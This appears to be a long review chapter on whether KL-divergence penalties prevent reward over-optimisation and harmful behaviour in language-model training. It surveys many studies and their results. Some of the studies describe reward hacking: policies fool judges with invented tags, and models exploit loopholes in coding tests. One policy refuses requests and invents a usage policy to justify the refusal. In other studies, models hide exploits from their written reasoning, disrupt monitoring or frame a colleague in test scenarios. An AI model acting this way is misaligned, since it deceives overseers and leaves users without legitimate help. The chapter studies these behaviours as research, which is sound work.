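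A reader of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL Penalty*, a blog post that presents the theorem informally, objected that such extreme rewards should be easy to spot during training. The criticism was accepted as fair, and the post now calls detecting these policies "difficult" instead of "impossible". The post's greater concern is future systems that could find extreme rewards without showing them in training. Bounded rewards also rule out the problem, so a checker that awards 0 or 1 cannot cause it. However, capping rewards can distort the task if extreme outcomes matter, as they do for an agent that trades shares.

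Zhang and colleagues propose limiting Rényi divergence, which penalises large probability ratios more heavily than KL does. For the policies in the table above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from 11.5 to 18.4 nats as KL falls towards zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence keeps the reward gain finite for a broad class of heavy tails. In their experiments, the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell under a KL penalty but levelled off under Rényi penalties. Part of this benefit may come from a stronger penalty, because they used β = 1 throughout and a policy's Rényi divergence is at least as large as its KL at the orders they tested.

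### When the reference only imitates a trusted person

So far the reference model has been the standard of good behaviour, but in practice it is usually a language model trained to imitate people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ask whether a policy that stays close to an imitator also stays close to the people being imitated.

A small KL divergence between a policy and an imitator does not guarantee a small divergence between the policy and the person being imitated, even if the imitator is close to that person. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, the imitator gives it a probability of 0.1%, and the policy takes it 1% of the time. KL(person, imitator) is 0.001 nats and KL(policy, imitator) is 0.014 nats, but KL(policy, person) is infinite.

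Cohen and colleagues argue that a careful imitator will leave this kind of opening. They study an idealised one that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight:

1. Take any explanation of how the person behaves, and choose an event that has never happened.
2. Write a second program that follows the first until that event and then pursues high reward by any means.
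3. Both programs fit the data equally well, because the event is not in the data. If the second is Δ bits longer, the imitator gives it 2^−Δ times the weight.
4. A policy that waits for the event and then switches therefore diverges from the imitator by at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats, however long it goes on pursuing reward.

If the switch takes 20 extra bits (about 13.9 nats), a limit of 14 nats over the agent's whole lifetime would allow it. More data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

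The theorem shows that such a policy exists within the limit, but not that training would find it. The ideal imitator is also impossible to build. An agent can still know how to earn reward in a situation too unfamiliar for it to predict what a person would do, because a goal such as winning a game can remain clear even in a strange position.

The researchers looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model. A policy played a teacher, Mixtral played the student, and the reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded. A fixed KL penalty had been either too weak once the policy found a good strategy or too strong for the policy to learn at all, so they built a network whose total KL divergence could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

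With 20 nats of divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Most of the divergence came at the start, since after a few empty turns, more of them were likely under Mixtral too. With 10 nats, the policy did this only some of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the untrained model's teaching over the 20-nat policy's in 88.7% of comparisons and over the 10-nat policy's in 84.7%. In longer conversations with the same total divergence, empty replies were at least as frequent even though the divergence per token was lower, which is a good reason to limit the total.

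The experiment showed that a policy can switch an imitator into a simple pattern with little divergence. That pattern, silence, is not dangerous, and the experiment did not test whether high-reward strategies are usually simple. Under the event bound, 10 nats is already enough to make any behaviour certain if the reference model shows it at least once in 22,000 conversations. The new concern is that an imitator may assign that much probability to a behaviour people would almost never show.

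Their proposed remedy is a more pessimistic imitator, described in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the person's behavior assigns to it, and uses the remaining probability to ask for help. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, a policy within a KL limit of this imitator is also within that limit of the person. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

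### Limiting the states and actions a policy visits

When an agent acts over many steps, small changes in each choice can lead to very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore limits the change in how often a policy visits each state-action pair. It measures this change with χ² divergence, which is the average of (new frequency/old frequency) − 1 over the pairs that the new policy visits.

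They assume that proxy and true reward have a correlation of r > 0 on the states and actions that the reference policy visits. With each gain in units of that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

We can see why by writing the proxy as r times the true reward plus an uncorrelated error with standard deviation √(1 − r²). Changing the policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The error can therefore account for at most √((1 − r²) · χ²) of the proxy gain, and the rest must come from the true reward. This argument requires only finite variances, so it holds for many heavy-tailed rewards.

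With a correlation of r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, a χ² of 1.5 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.33. At a χ² of 4, the guarantee is −0.25, so the policy might be worse than the reference. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) derive a tighter bound, which raises 0.33 to 0.38. They also point out that the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward in situations the reference policy never visits, where it could be arbitrarily bad. Neither guarantee applies to policies that reach those situations.

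Laidlaw and colleagues compared several divergence limits in tasks with flawed rewards, using the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. For single chatbot responses, limiting divergence in actions is the same as limiting divergence in state visits.

| Limit | Glucose control (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no training | −72.6 | −12.26 | 16.37 |
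| None | −599.0 | −29.57 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −73.4 | −12.20 | 16.81 |
| χ² on actions | −74.8 | −12.29 | 16.94 |
| KL on states and actions | −48.9 | −11.73 | – |
| χ² on states and actions | −47.6 | −11.17 | – |

In the glucose task, nearly all the improvement came from limiting the divergence of visits, and the choice between KL and χ² made little difference. The table uses the best penalty strength for each method, chosen by true reward, which a developer usually could not measure. The researchers also had to estimate the divergence of visits with a neural network, so the theorem does not strictly cover the policies they trained.

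The guarantee is hard to use at the divergences common in language model training. χ² is at least e^KL − 1, so a policy 10 nats from its reference has a χ² of at least 22,000. Even with a correlation of 0.99, the proxy reward would have to rise by about 21 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement in the true reward. If the proxy has Gaussian-like tails with σ equal to its standard deviation, a policy 10 nats from its reference can raise it by at most 4.5 standard deviations.

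## Does limiting divergence prevent reward over-optimisation?

Reward over-optimisation begins when training keeps raising the proxy reward but the gold reward, the better measure of quality, starts to fall. Lambert treats it as a measurement problem. The policy gets better at earning the reward model's score, even on validation data, but the score no longer tracks what users want. The fall tends to come after the policy has moved some way from the reference model. A KL limit would therefore be a good remedy if gold reward peaked at a predictable divergence, or if a penalty improved the policy more than stopping training early.

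### Replacing the human judges with a model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more quality judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. This "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. The policy was usually a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model already fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. They shifted all rewards so that the starting policy's average was 0, and scaled the gold reward to a variance of 1.

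They optimised the proxy reward in two ways. One was PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-n involves no training, and its divergence has an exact formula:

KL(best-of-n, reference) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Let u be the share of the reference model's responses that a given response beats. For a single random response, every value of u from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Picking the best of n responses multiplies the probability of a response by n · uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that factor, ln n + (n − 1) ln u, over the responses picked. The average of ln u over those responses is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Picking the best of 10 responses gives a divergence of 1.4 nats, the best of 1,000 gives 5.9, and the best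 of 60,000 gives 10.

One of the test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, the one that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The highest-scoring of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The highest-scoring of 30,000 was about potholes, and the gold reward recovered to 0.55. Although rewards are this erratic on single questions, their averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

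### Where the gold reward peaks

Gao and colleagues found that the average gold reward depends on d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best-of-n: gold reward = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (a − b · ln d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/2b. For reinforcement learning, setting the slope to zero puts it at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is b · d. With illustrative values of a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the reinforcement learning curve looks like this:

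| KL from the starting model | Gold reward |
|---|---|
| 1 nat | 0.50 |
| 5 nats | 0.76 |
| 20 nats (peak) | 0.90 |
| 50 nats | 0.77 |
| 100 nats | 0.39 |
| 150 nats | −0.01 |

At 150 nats, the policy is slightly worse than the model it started from, although its proxy reward may still be rising.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold reward up to n = 60,000. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after seeing all the data, so its fit is weaker evidence. This formula also fails very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

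Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy can't explain why gold reward falls, because it would only make the gain smaller. If the noise and the gold reward had equal variance, gold reward would still rise by half as much as the proxy on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to errors the reward model makes on answers unlike its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when longer answers are no longer better.

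Larger reward models had a smaller b, and for reinforcement learning a stayed about the same, so gold reward peaked at a higher KL and reached a higher value. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the smaller policy and gained less from training, but it peaked at almost the same KL.

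### Is the penalty just early stopping?

Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a lower KL, but the gold reward at a given KL was the same with or without the penalty. The proxy reward was higher in the penalised runs, so the gap between proxy and gold was wider. They therefore left the penalty out of their other experiments.

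If this result held in every setting, a KL controller with its target set to the divergence where gold reward peaks would achieve no higher gold reward than stopping the run at that point. The controller would still be convenient, since nobody would have to stop the run at the right moment, but the proxy reward would overstate the policy's quality by more than it would with early stopping.

The researchers warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO itself limits each update, which slows the policy's movement away from the starting model. This limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty did, but the researchers could not explain why.

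*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also warns against using KL to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimise. Some of a policy's divergence may be unrelated to reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot at a low KL. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward instead, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. In the comments on a forum post about the paper, with the same title, the main reason given for using KL was that earlier papers had used it.

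Lambert writes in the textbook that a higher KL penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL, although training may need more steps to reach that KL. Gao and colleagues found that a higher penalty did not improve gold reward at a given KL, and that it widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. To test this, researchers could train policies from the same starting model against the same reward model, with several values of β and several seeds and learning rates for each, and compare the gold rewards of checkpoints at equal KL. Stronger penalties should give higher gold rewards if Lambert is right, and the same gold rewards if Gao and colleagues' result is general. The runs must be long enough, and the penalties weak enough, for every policy to pass the peak in gold reward, because a policy that settles before the peak provides no evidence about over-optimisation.

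### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO shows the same pattern, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β each, using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters trained to summarise Reddit posts. In place of a gold reward, it uses the rate at which GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

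With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Runs with a low β, which could move furthest from the reference model, often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. Under the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL values than the larger ones and began to over-optimise almost immediately.

IPO kept KL lower at the same β, and with the largest model it showed little or no over-optimisation. Its loss is (βM − 1)², where M is the margin between the two responses' log-ratios. This loss is smallest at a margin of 1/β nats, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

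The reinforcement learning formula from 2022 fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in √KL, the shape Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as √KL grows, but they do not favour either of these two formulas.

Two other findings make a KL budget harder to use. Neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the model's implicit reward on preference pairs reliably indicated summary quality, so a developer can't find where quality peaks from training statistics. Under a tight KL budget, the implicit reward also depended more on length, a simple feature that is easy to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a tightly constrained model relies on the simplest patterns in the data. Correcting the loss for length did not remove the over-optimisation.

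### Limiting the reward instead

Another approach is to stop increasing the reward once it reaches a chosen level. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write the next line of a dialogue. One reward measured how closely the reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. The gold reward was an average of other measures of text quality and variety.

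Gold reward rose and then fell as either proxy increased, and as KL increased. The researchers call the value at which a proxy stops being useful its proxy point. When they fitted both proxies together, the best pair of values differed from the two proxy points found separately, and training to that pair worked better than training to the separate points.

Their most successful method reverses the usual objective. Instead of maximising reward within a KL limit, it minimises KL while requiring each reward to equal its proxy point:

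1. Train several policies, measure the gold reward along the way, and estimate the proxy points.
2. Give each reward its own Lagrange multiplier, which sets its weight in training.
3. Raise the weight of a reward that is below its proxy point, and lower the weight of one that is above it.
4. Once both rewards reach their targets, use the remaining freedom to move the policy back towards the starting model.

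On average over five seeds, this method and a close variant beat ordinary PPO with an adaptive KL penalty. To make the comparison fair, Moskovitz and colleagues tuned PPO's fixed reward weights over ten runs, the same number they used to find the proxy points. The constrained method also held up better when trained for three times as long.

The targets had to be accurate. Setting them 10% too low made the gold reward level off at a lower value, and setting them 10% too high brought over-optimisation back. A search during training could find the targets in a single run, but this still required measuring the gold reward. A developer who can measure it regularly can also use ordinary early stopping.

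A later test on larger models was less favourable. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* that a version of the method kept the proxy reward near its target while the gold reward, the measure of quality, continued to change.

### Staying where the reward model is accurate

Dai and colleagues argue that fine-tuning should keep the model to text similar to what the reward model was trained on, rather than limit its distance from the starting model. They added a second output to the reward model that predicts the next token in the reward model's training data. They call a token unsupported if this output gives it zero probability in its context.

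They then collected responses from throughout training and compared each with one from the starting model. When the responses contained only supported tokens, the proxy agreed with the gold model about which response was better 75.91% of the time, about the same as on its test set. For responses with unsupported tokens, agreement dropped to 58.10%, not far above chance.

Behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO) assigns the lowest possible value to any unsupported token and leaves the values of other tokens unchanged. The policy learns to avoid text that the reward model can't score reliably, but BSPO doesn't limit how far the policy can move within familiar text.

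The gold model was based on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and the proxies had 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion. The policy was Alpaca-7B. With all three proxies, BSPO's gold reward rose throughout training and ended higher than that of any other method. Most of the other methods, including ensembles of four reward models, over-optimised, and their use of unsupported tokens rose sharply as they did.

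Dai and colleagues also tested the KL penalty with several coefficients. Gold reward rose consistently only while the policy stayed close to the starting model, and over-optimisation began at divergences where BSPO was still improving. This fits the warning that KL counts every kind of change. A KL limit loose enough to allow all the useful changes also allows some that the reward model can't score reliably.

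BSPO does not help when the reward model incorrectly scores text similar to its training data. It may also work poorly on prompts unlike that data, since these may have no supported response.

### Flat rewards and moving references

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses a different sign of error. If two nearly identical responses receive very different rewards, the reward model is probably wrong about at least one of them. The method therefore steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward by penalising the size of the policy's gradient. At each update, it computes the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny step along it, computes the gradient again, and uses the difference to find a flatter direction. The supporting proof assumes continuous actions and a bell-curve policy, so it does not directly cover language models. The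 method also offers no protection where the reward is flat but wrong.

The study tested this on general instructions with Qwen 2.5 models. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and judged the final responses against reference answers:

| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
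| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The researchers tuned the strength of each penalty and stopped every run early according to its win rate during training. The second and third rows show that runs with a KL penalty beat unpenalised runs by 4 to 9 percentage points at every model size. This bears on the 2022 result, because the two should do about equally well if a KL penalty only imitates early stopping. However, the researchers did not compare these runs at equal KL, and most of the results come from single runs. When they repeated the whole process twice more for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gradient penalty beat the KL penalty both times, but reference resets did best in the repeat with the most accurate reward model.

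A summarisation experiment gives clearer evidence that KL does not determine the gold reward, which came from an 8-billion-parameter reward model. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model had a win rate of 62.2% with a tuned fixed penalty and 78.1% with the reference model reset every 200 steps. Two of the other three models also improved with resets, and one stayed about the same. Resets changed DPO's results by less than two points in either direction.

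The study also compared a β of 0.3 with resets against a fixed β of 0.06, which in theory lead to the same policy after several rounds. By step 1,200 the two runs had similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward, so the policy's path during training mattered as well as its distance from the initial policy. The researchers suggest that continuing to train after the reward levels off, before each reset, moves the policy to a flatter region where the reward model is more accurate.

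### Judges and checkers that can be fooled

The same study trained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with two kinds of reward. One was a set of rules that compared the final answer with the known one and checked the format. The other replaced the correctness check with a score from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, which also had the correct answer. The figures are accuracy on test problems:

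| Method | Rules, 0.5 billion | Rules, 1.5 billion | Judge, 0.5 billion | Judge, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When rules supplied the reward, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one. When the language model acted as judge, the penalty kept the larger model from collapsing. Models trained without it had learned to get undeserved high scores from the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The study used a β of 0.05 without tuning it for these tasks, so a better value might have lowered accuracy less under the rules or given more protection under the judge.

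*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found no such protection in a larger test. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model, as the gold judge and fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores. Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge, which scored responses without reasoning first, ended with a high score from that judge and a poor one from gpt-oss-120b. Using a larger non-reasoning judge only delayed the fall in the gpt-oss-120b score. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B against the largest non-reasoning judge, which had 14 billion parameters, with β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Reward hacking was similar at all five values. They compared the runs by β and not by KL, so a much stronger penalty might still have prevented reward hacking, though perhaps by preventing most of the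 learning too.

A gold model can miss over-optimisation completely. With judges that reasoned before scoring, scores from the gold model, gpt-oss-120b, kept rising even though the best-scoring policy had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that banned it, and add a note praising its own refusal. Liu and colleagues found this pattern in all of the more than 100 responses they read. GPT-4.1 also preferred the policy's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's in about 90% of comparisons. These results are a reason for caution about every experiment here that relies on a gold model.

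Two other studies from 2026 describe how a policy can exploit the reward while incurring only a small KL penalty. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers training without known answers, where a response earns reward if its final answer matches the majority of the model's own attempts. A policy can earn full reward by always giving the same answer. The penalty adds up over tokens, so changing only the answer incurs a much smaller penalty than changing the reasoning. At half a nat per token, for example, changing ten answer tokens adds 5 nats of divergence, while changing 1,000 reasoning tokens adds 500. The penalty therefore favours a policy that keeps its reasoning unchanged and gives one answer every time.

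*ARMOR* (2026) tests divergence penalties in mathematics training when they should help most. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model until just before its validation score began to fall, then used that best checkpoint as the reference. Standard penalties still failed, which the researchers attribute to the direction of the divergence. KL(policy, reference) stays fairly low when a policy collapses onto a few shortcuts that the reference model already uses. If the reference takes a shortcut 10% of the time, taking it every time gives a divergence of only 2.3 nats.

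### Can a developer set the budget in advance?

When the optimiser, starting model and reward model stay the same, KL predicts the peak in gold reward reasonably well. Gold reward follows a smooth curve as KL increases, so a developer who has measured part of the curve can estimate the rest. But fitting the curve requires gold rewards, so a developer can't set the first KL budget from KL alone.

The peak's location is also very sensitive to the coefficients. In the illustrative curve, raising b by 10% moves the peak from 20 nats to 13, and lowering it by 10% moves it to 35. But the curve is fairly flat near the top, so if the true peak is at 20 nats, stopping at 13 or 35 loses less than 5% of the gain in gold reward. A rough budget could therefore work well, as long as the curve keeps its shape.

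Limiting divergence is not guaranteed to prevent reward over-optimisation. In the experiments with reasoning judges, scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then rose sharply once the policies had found effective ways to exploit the judge. No curve fitted to the early steps would have predicted this. Gao and colleagues had cautioned that their formulas might break down once models were capable enough to manipulate the reward model. Very rare, extreme errors in the reward can also make a small KL uninformative.

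A KL budget does not transfer well to a new setup either. The peak moves with the size of the reward model, the amount of preference data, the training objective and the use of reference resets. It also moves if the reward model is retrained during the run. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances d from each round of retraining add up, the 2022 formula puts the peak after k rounds at k times the original distance, or k² times the KL. With four rounds, a peak at 20 nats would move to about 320. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail if the rounds become too short.

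An alternative is to check the limit during use. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studies robots that plan by sampling many possible movements and favouring those with a high learned reward. It derives a limit on how strongly to favour them from a bound based on χ² divergence. The planner can check this limit using the weights it has already given its samples. Language model training has no equally simple check, so a developer needs a pilot run with regular human evaluation to find a sensible KL target. The target can guide later runs with the same setup, but a new reward model or training method requires another pilot.

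## Does limiting divergence reduce harmful behaviour?

A falling gold reward means worse answers, but not necessarily harmful ones. Whether limiting divergence also makes a model safer depends first on how the reference model behaves. A penalty for moving away from the reference model should help preserve safe behaviour if that model already refuses dangerous requests and gives honest advice, but it should hinder safety training if the reference model has had none. Experiments with both kinds of reference model mostly support this.

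### Flawed advice and emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow flawed task. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when models they had trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This worries companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because the customer's data may show little sign of the problem.

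Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested several defences that such a company could build into training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with safety training, on 5,400 examples of insecure code or of subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. They asked the fine-tuned model eight general questions, each in three formats, and a language model scored the answers. An answer counted as misaligned only if it was both harmful and coherent.

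One defence added a KL penalty to the training loss:

loss = ordinary loss on the example + λ · KL

Here λ plays the role of β, and the reference is the original model. This is supervised training, so the trainer measures KL on the training examples instead of on the policy's own responses.

With λ = 0.1, the share of misaligned answers fell from 25.3% to 2.2% after training on legal advice and from 19.8% to 1.6% after medical advice. The 32-billion-parameter version showed a similar pattern, with a fall from 40.8% to 5.8% after legal advice. Kaczér and colleagues also tried other values on the smaller model. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to the general questions, and to new questions from the field the model had trained on:

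| λ | Medical: general questions | Medical: same field | Legal: general questions | Legal: same field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 19.8% | 51.7% | 25.3% | 22.7% |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% | 23.5% | 22.1% |
| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% | 18.4% | 19.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% | 3.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 6.6% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Each figure comes from a single run. The legal result at λ = 0.1 is 3.0% here but 2.2% in the main comparison, so small differences mean little.

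The medical results are most informative at λ = 0.03, where broad misalignment fell by about half but the model learned to give bad medical advice as well as it did without a penalty. The penalty therefore did more than slow all learning. At λ = 0.1 and above, it also held back learning of the narrow task. Bad medical advice is undesirable, but Kaczér and colleagues treat the model's ability to learn it as a sign that customers could still teach the model something unusual.

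Fine-tuning may cause emergent misalignment partly by making a model forget its safety training. That would be consistent with *RL's Razor*, which linked lower divergence to less forgetting.

### What the penalty prevents a model from learning

Kaczér and colleagues tested whether the model could still learn a harmless task under the penalty by training it on arithmetic with redefined operators, such as + and × swapped. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on three versions of the task. With the penalty, accuracy was 0% or 1%, the same as before training. The penalty did not lower performance when the operators kept their usual meanings, or on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, where the model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it.

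The failure on arithmetic is more complete than one would expect from a coefficient of λ = 0.1. Suppose the original model gives the correct new answer a probability of 0.001. If the loss and the KL are both averaged per token, the best trade-off at this λ still gives that answer a probability of about 97%. The penalty may have been stronger than the coefficient implies, for example if the code summed the KL over tokens but averaged the loss. Training may also have stopped well before reaching the best trade-off.

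The same problem appeared in a milder form in reinforcement learning. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on school mathematics reached 90.7% accuracy with no penalty, 87.7% at β = 0.1 and 78.3% at β = 0.3. At β = 1, its accuracy was 61.3%, lower than the 66.3% it had before training. These figures are averages over three runs.

The best overall defence did not use KL at all. It mixed safe examples into the training data, chosen as follows:

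1. Start with a large collection of harmless questions and good answers.
2. Measure how probable each answer is under the original model, and under several models that the researchers had deliberately misaligned using other data.
3. Prefer answers that are much less probable under the misaligned models.
4. Leave out refusals, because too many of them made the trained model's answers to general questions incoherent.

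With 5% added data, this method cut broad misalignment to between 0.3% and 1.5% on all four datasets. The model still learned the narrow tasks and the redefined arithmetic. But the KL penalty kept answers more coherent, and it reduced misalignment more on some datasets with the larger model. After medical training, the 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 2.5% of the time with the penalty and 7.9% with the added data. Raising the added data to 50% reduced the 7.9% rate to 0.4%.

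Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues ranked the methods differently in *Selective Generalization*, which compared seven defences. Adding alignment data to the training mix was not enough to prevent misalignment, and a KL penalty beat more sophisticated methods. They measured KL on the alignment data. A penalty measured on the new task's examples directly opposes what those examples teach, whereas one measured on other prompts mainly opposes side effects. They still found a consistent trade-off between capabilities and alignment.

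### Does the protection last?

The KL penalty may work only while it is applied. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found that a KL penalty suppressed emergent misalignment, but very little further training without it was enough for the misalignment to spread. Soligo and colleagues argue that a model can become broadly misaligned with a smaller change to its parameters than narrow misalignment requires, and that the broad solution is more stable. If so, the penalty holds the model at a narrow solution that ordinary training would soon move it away from. A company that used the penalty in one round of fine-tuning could not assume that the model would stay safe through the next.

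Stopping training early may provide much of the same protection. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, a 2026 study of emergent misalignment, found that models mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned. Early stopping avoided the problem in most cases while keeping over 90% of task performance. When intermediate versions of the model were unavailable, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment. Only 2 of the 12 open models tested became misaligned consistently, so results from one model family may not carry over to others.

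*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found emergent misalignment to be brittle, and suggested that it may partly reflect surface features of the training data and the choice of evaluation. This doesn't account for the fall from 25.3% to 2.2%, because the models compared were trained on the same examples. But a defence that suppresses a brittle behaviour may not suppress one that training has established more firmly.

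### Coding tests with loopholes

In reinforcement learning, a model can discover bad behaviour without being shown examples, by exploiting weaknesses in the tests that score its work. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that models which learned such exploits in the company's coding environments also became misaligned on unrelated evaluations. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this result with open models and tools.

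The researchers trained four models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on programming problems whose tests had known loopholes. In the experiments that varied β, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. The researchers set β to 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and all four models learned to exploit the tests at most of these values. Another set of runs, on a 32-billion-parameter model, also included β = 0.1. In those runs, the model learned to exploit the tests sooner when β was lower.

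Arithmetic suggests why such small penalties did not prevent the exploits. If the reference model exploits the tests 1% of the time, doing so every time requires a divergence of at least 4.6 nats, which at β = 0.02 is a penalty of about 0.09. The training method rescales rewards as GRPO does, so with all-or-nothing rewards, passing the tests earns at least 2 points more than failing them.

Training on problems with loopholes had mixed effects on misalignment. Most models became more likely to disrupt monitoring or frame a colleague in test scenarios than models trained on the same problems without loopholes, but the largest barely changed. Golechha and colleagues came to expect somewhat more misalignment without a penalty. However, the 7-billion-parameter model's average over six evaluations was 4.0% with no penalty and 4.3% at β = 0.02. Some models had first trained on about 70,000 synthetic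 documents describing the loopholes, and one of these models framed a colleague in 65% of tests. These runs all used β = 0, so they provide no evidence about whether a penalty would have helped.

A more worrying difference appeared in the reasoning the models wrote before submitting code. With the higher penalty (β = 0.02), the reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem, but the model then submitted an exploit. The 7-billion-parameter model exploited the tests at similar rates with and without the penalty, but with the penalty it hid this from its written reasoning substantially more often, even though the prompt had told it to make its reasoning match its output. Golechha and colleagues do not claim that the penalty caused the difference, because they had not checked it beyond two experiments or with more random seeds.

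These runs do not test the argument from *Don't Peek at the Answer*, but it may apply here too: changing only a short piece of code can incur a much smaller penalty than also changing a long chain of reasoning. If so, a penalty meant to keep a model safe would make its exploits harder to catch by monitoring its reasoning.

### When a checker leaves safety alone

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) proves a bound on how much training against a checker can change safety. The proof's main idea comes from the formula for the best KL-penalised policy, which multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by exp(reward/β)/Z. The average of any safety score therefore changes by the covariance, under the reference model, between that score and the multiplier. If safe and unsafe responses pass the check equally often, the covariance is zero and average safety stays the same,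 whatever the value of β.

This condition fails when the tests have loopholes. Suppose that on a hard problem, the reference model passes the tests honestly 2% of the time, passes by an exploit 2% of the time and fails otherwise. As β approaches zero, the best policy always passes, but uses an exploit half the time. A larger β would reduce the number of exploits, but also the number of honest solutions in the same proportion. Fixing the tests would remove the reward for exploits without penalising honest solutions.

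### Safety training changes the first few tokens

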